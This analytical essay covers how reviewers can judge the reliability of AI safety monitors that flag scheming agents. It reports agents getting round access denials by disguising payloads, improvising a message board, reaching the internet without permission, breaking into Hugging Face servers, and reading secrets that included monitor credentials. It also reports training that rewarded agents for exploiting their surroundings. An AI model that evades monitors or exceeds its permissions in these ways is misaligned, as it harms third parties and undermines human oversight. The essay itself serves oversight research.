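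Many of the 1,000 alerts came from red-teaming, in which staff play the attacker, so the total is hard to interpret even for the people who reviewed the alerts. Suppose that 600 were tests and 400 came from ordinary work, and that 40 of those 400 were real problems. A reviewer who counted every test as a correct alert would calculate a positive predictive value of 64%, but for ordinary work alone it would be 10%. The reviewer also couldn't calculate the monitor's hit rate on the tests without knowing how many the red team had run. The monitor would have caught 92% of 650 tests, but only 20% of 3,000.

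Some alerts are also hard to classify as right or wrong. In one case Tarre describes, an agent was denied access and tried several ways around the restriction. It disguised suspicious content and built a payload in small steps so that no single step looked alarming, then gave up and finished the task within the rules. One reviewer might call this a real problem, and another a false alarm because nothing came of it.

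OpenAI traced that behaviour partly to the wording of its instructions to the agent. After it changed the wording, similar incidents became less frequent but didn't stop. A reviewer who didn't know about the change could easily have concluded from the drop in alerts that the monitor was getting worse at detecting these incidents.

### What a reviewer can conclude from zero

The natural conclusion from five months without a top-level alert is that scheming is very rare or absent, and that may well be true. But the count depends both on how often agents scheme and on how often the monitor recognises it. If the monitor recognises a share *h* of scheming sessions and there were *m* of them, the chance that it would flag none is

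(1 − *h*)^*m*

The table gives the largest number of scheming sessions that would still leave at least a 5% chance of no top-level alerts.

| Monitor's hit rate for scheming | Scheming sessions that zero alerts can't rule out |
|---|---|
| 80% | 1 |
| 50% | 4 |
| 10% | 28 |
| 1% | 298 |

A reviewer can conclude a lot from zero alerts if they already know that the monitor is good at recognising scheming, but the lack of alerts doesn't show how good it is. The formula also assumes that the monitor has an independent chance of catching a scheming agent in each session. If every scheming agent used the same trick and the monitor didn't recognise it, there could be any number of them without raising an alert.

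If the monitor read at least 20 million sessions and gave none of them its top rating, its false alarm rate at that level is probably below 1 in 6 million harmless sessions. A first top-level alert would be unusual enough to deserve immediate attention, although reviewers would have no earlier ones to help them judge how likely it was to be real.

If the red team had staged scheming sessions and the monitor had given them its top rating, the absence of real ones would be much more reassuring.

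The clean record also went out of date quickly. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into the servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. The agents ran on a newer model, GPT-5.6 Sol, and an unreleased research model, and they were taking security tests. The March figures covered ordinary coding work, so the break-in doesn't show that the monitor had missed anything before March. But a reviewer who had assumed the zero applied to OpenAI's agents in general would have been badly wrong by July.

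Training can also change the base rate of misbehavior. According to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026), agents in one training run increasingly learned to probe and exploit their surroundings when the tools they were supposed to use didn't work. In some cases the training rewarded them for it.

### Everything that employees had reported

OpenAI also said in March that the monitor had flagged every interaction that employees had separately reported, along with others that might have gone unnoticed. Comparing the monitor's list with the employees' list gives an informal overlap estimate. Since the monitor caught everything the employees reported, its estimated hit rate is 100% and the estimated number of problems missed by both is zero.

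The value of that estimate depends on the length of the employees' list, which Tarre doesn't give. If employees reported 5 sessions, a monitor with a 55% hit rate would catch all of them about one time in 20. For the same chance of catching every session, the hit rate would be 74% with 10 reports and 94% with 50.

Even a long list of employee reports would be weak evidence, because employees can only report what they notice. If an agent deletes the wrong files, its user is likely to notice, and a monitor should spot it fairly easily too. Suppose a monitor catches all of 50 blatant harmful sessions but only 5 of 50 subtle ones. If employees report 20 of the blatant sessions and none of the subtle ones, the monitor will have caught every reported session but only 55% of all the harmful ones.

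The result also depends on what counts as flagged. If the monitor gave a reported session a low severity rating, that session could count as a success in this comparison even though no reviewer would have opened it.

Employee reports are an especially poor test of how well the monitor would catch an agent trying to avoid detection, because that agent would also hide its behaviour from the user. One reply is that the agent would first have to work out how to evade the monitor. Models seem to have little control over what appears in their chain of thought, so a monitor that reads the chain of thought should catch this planning.

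This reply is less convincing now than it was in March. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) explains that Anthropic's researchers and others have become more concerned that models will do more of their thinking without writing it down. Anthropic found that Claude Mythos 5.2 was much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without written reasoning. OpenAI has reported that the chain of thought of GPT-6 Astra is harder to monitor than that of GPT-5.6 Sol.

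OpenAI said it couldn't yet confidently measure how much the monitor missed in open-ended real traffic, and it did not present the employee reports as a measurement of the hit rate. It said that measuring the misses would take more targeted tests and red-teaming. The monitor scored perfectly on a separate test in which an agent tried to sabotage code changes, but OpenAI noted that the test was easier than real work in several ways.

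The monitor did not cover less than 0.1% of traffic, mostly from custom or local setups. For 20 million sessions, 0.1% is 20,000. This gap would hardly affect the hit rate if harmful sessions were spread evenly, but it would matter much more if agents were most likely to misbehave in unusual setups.

### A correct alert and a decision to carry on

On 27 June 2026, a few weeks before the Hugging Face breach, a security monitoring tool alerted OpenAI to suspicious activity. Axios reports that responders traced it to agents that had improvised a message board and were using it to move through the network. The staff on call decided they didn't need to stop the evaluation. A month earlier, an internal team had seen an agent using the message board and agents reaching the internet when they weren't allowed to.

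In the July breach, agents ran their own code on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers and gained full control of at least one machine. OpenAI later wrote that, in hindsight, some early signals could have triggered an earlier response.

The staff on call seem to have understood that the alert was accurate. They had to judge how dangerous the activity was, and they couldn't have learned that even from an exact positive predictive value. Agents in a security test are supposed to find and exploit weaknesses, so the alert may have looked like one of the benign triggers that security analysts describe. For the next few weeks, anyone who judged the decision by whether harm had followed would also have thought it was right.

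It's hard to say how bad the decision was. Judging it fairly would require knowing how many similar alerts staff had dismissed without harm, and accounts of a breach naturally focus on the one alert that mattered.

The agents also read 956 secrets stored in OpenAI's systems, including credentials for the sensors of its security monitoring tool. There is no indication that they used these to interfere with the tool. But when a monitor raises no alerts, reviewers of AI agents have to consider that the agents may have tampered with it, a risk that chemical plant operators don't face from the containers they monitor.

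A scan can also miss incidents because the relevant transcripts were never included in it. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) explains that staff looking for similar incidents used an AI-run search to choose the roughly 141,000 transcripts for their first scan, and that this search overlooked the set containing the fourth incident. Someone who knew only how well the scan worked on the transcripts it received would have overestimated how much it could find.

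The later, much larger scan found the four known incidents again and no others as serious. This is encouraging, but a scan that catches 47% of such incidents would find all four about one time in 20. The four incidents were also a weaker test of the scan than four unrelated ones would have been, because they all happened in evaluations built by the same outside partner and staff already knew about them when they planned the scan.

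### Four layers before a human

OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) describes a more elaborate system, in place by October, with four automatic layers followed by a human response. Layer 0 consists of probes that read a model's internal activity. In layer 1, a model reviews what the agent did. In layer 2, an AI agent investigates, and layer 3 is a further automated investigation.

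This kind of chain can make a reviewer's alerts much more accurate while increasing the number of misses. Suppose each layer receives only what the previous layer passed on, and passes on 90% of the harmful sessions and 10% of the harmless ones. These rates are invented for illustration. The table shows what happens to the 100,000 sessions in the worked example, 10 of them harmful, when four such layers filter them.

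| Passed on by | Harmful sessions | Harmless sessions | Positive predictive value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Layer 0 | 9.0 | 9,999 | 0.09% |
| Layer 1 | 8.1 | 1,000 | 0.8% |
| Layer 2 | 7.3 | 100 | 7% |
| Layer 3 | 6.6 | 10 | 40% |

The layered system would catch only 66% of harmful sessions, compared with 80% for the single monitor in the worked example. Reviewers at the end of the chain would probably still think it far better, because two in five of their alerts would be real, compared with about one in 64 with the single monitor. It would also waste less of their time.

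The calculation assumes that the layers make independent errors. But every layer would probably flag a blatant case, and a harmless session wrongly flagged by one layer would often be wrongly flagged by the next. The system would therefore lose fewer harmful sessions than the table shows and send more harmless ones to reviewers. The people who maintain the system could measure this by sending test cases through it and recording where each one stopped. Reviewers couldn't measure it themselves because they see only the sessions that every layer flagged.

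### Which checks reveal which numbers

OpenAI lists several ways to evaluate the monitor: tests on recorded incidents and simulated attacks, audits of current internal traffic, and red-teaming. Each can reveal something different. Most results go first to people other than the reviewers.

Recorded incidents are more convincing than invented ones because they are real, but they leave out incidents that went undetected. Suppose that 20 harmful sessions occurred, the monitor caught 12, and employees reported 2 of the other 8. The developer then has 14 recorded incidents. If it tests the same monitor on them, the monitor will catch 12, or 86%, although it caught only 60% of all the harmful sessions. Recorded incidents are more useful for comparing versions, because they show whether an updated monitor still catches what the old one caught.

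Simulated attacks have the same strengths and limits as other planted test cases. Audits of current traffic can reveal misses only if they include sessions the monitor didn't flag. Like any random audit for rare problems, they also need very large samples.

| Source of evidence | What it can reveal | Who learns it first |
|---|---|---|
| Human response to alerts | Positive predictive value, if reviewers judge correctly | Reviewers |
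| Recorded incidents | Hit rate on problems that someone has already found | Staff who test the monitor |
| Simulated attacks | Hit rate on attacks that testers thought of | Staff who test the monitor |
| Audits of unflagged traffic | Number of misses, or an upper limit on it | Auditors |
| Red-teaming | Ways to evade the monitor | The red team and whoever receives its report |

Reviewers therefore learn the hit rate only if someone tells them the results of the other checks. Outside testers' findings reach even fewer people at first. In a three-week stress test described in *Red-Teaming OpenAI's Internal Agent Monitoring Systems*, Rein and Kaufman (2026) found several vulnerabilities. Their 61-page report went to OpenAI's researchers and security staff.

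OpenAI has since arranged for more outside organisations to independently assess its models, safeguards and monitoring systems. *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published in November 2026, names Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce. Their results could help reviewers, who otherwise depend on their employer's own tests of its monitor.

Reviewers can also learn from published cases. In September 2026, OpenAI's *Our framework for reporting model misalignment* introduced a process for tracking and disclosing misbehaviour, along with six reports on unexpected or worrying behaviour from the previous six months. Such reports can show reviewers what a real problem looks like, but not how common real problems are, because developers choose cases that are interesting. Reviewers who learned mainly from these reports might greatly overestimate how many of their alerts are real.

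OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* (December 2026) discusses the limits of three kinds of evidence about whether its models behave as intended: fixed tests, monitoring during training and deployment, and auditing by people who try to provoke bad behaviour. One concern with fixed tests is that the results may not hold outside the test, and another is that the model may be able to tell it is being tested.

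Both concerns also apply to tests of monitors. An agent that recognises a simulated attack as a test might misbehave more openly than in ordinary work, perhaps because it assumes the testers want it to. The monitor would then catch a higher share of simulated cases than of real ones. If the agent instead behaved better because it suspected a test, there would be fewer cases to catch, and the developer would learn less about the monitor.

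### Alerts that reviewers can't check by reading

As models write down less of their reasoning, developers are looking for other ways to watch them. Anthropic's interpretability team is putting more effort into white-box monitoring, which reads a model's internal activity directly. Anthropic already runs monitors based on tools that translate this activity into text, but Lindsey says the tools are not yet reliable enough to be a primary line of defence.

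White-box monitors could detect intentions that never appear in a transcript, but this makes their alerts harder for a reviewer to judge. Suppose a white-box monitor raises 10 alerts, all correct, but only 4 of the transcripts contain visible evidence. A reviewer who checks the alerts by reading the transcripts will probably close the other 6 as false alarms. The monitor's recorded positive predictive value will then be 40% instead of 100%.

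The developer would be wrong to respond by raising the threshold or giving the monitor less influence, because the 6 rejected alerts were the most valuable. A monitor that reads transcripts might have caught the other 4 anyway.

Reviewers may also make the opposite error. If they know that the monitor can detect things they can't see, they may accept its alerts even when the transcript gives them no reason to. They would then find a false alert as convincing as a true one. To judge whether the monitor is right, they need results from tests in which someone knows the truth, such as tests on models that researchers have trained to hide a particular aim. Reviewers can't rely on comparing the monitor with their own judgment, because it is there to find what they miss.

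### The lack of experiments on reviewers

There appears to be no published controlled experiment on how reviewers of AI safety monitors judge the monitors' reliability. Tarre and Axios describe what OpenAI's staff did with alerts, but not how often they thought the alerts were right or how much they thought the monitor missed. The closest evidence comes from security analysts, who use monitors to detect intruders rather than misbehaving agents.

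One reason may be that there are few reviewers to study. Reading 50 sessions a week at ten minutes each takes about one working day, so a developer may need only a few people even if difficult cases take much longer. Several of the experiments on advisers needed hundreds of participants to detect moderate effects. Researchers could recruit software engineers instead, but engineers new to the monitor couldn't show how months of mostly false alarms affect a reviewer's opinion of it.

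A developer that already plants test cases could, with little extra work, collect some direct evidence of whether reviewers' beliefs about the monitor are accurate. Before announcing the results, it could ask each reviewer to estimate what share of the planted sessions the monitor flagged and what share of ordinary alerts were real. It could then compare the first estimate with the test results and the second with careful investigations of the alerts. Repeating the questions after an unannounced update would show whether reviewers had noticed a change, though the developer would need to make sure the update didn't put anything at risk in the meantime.
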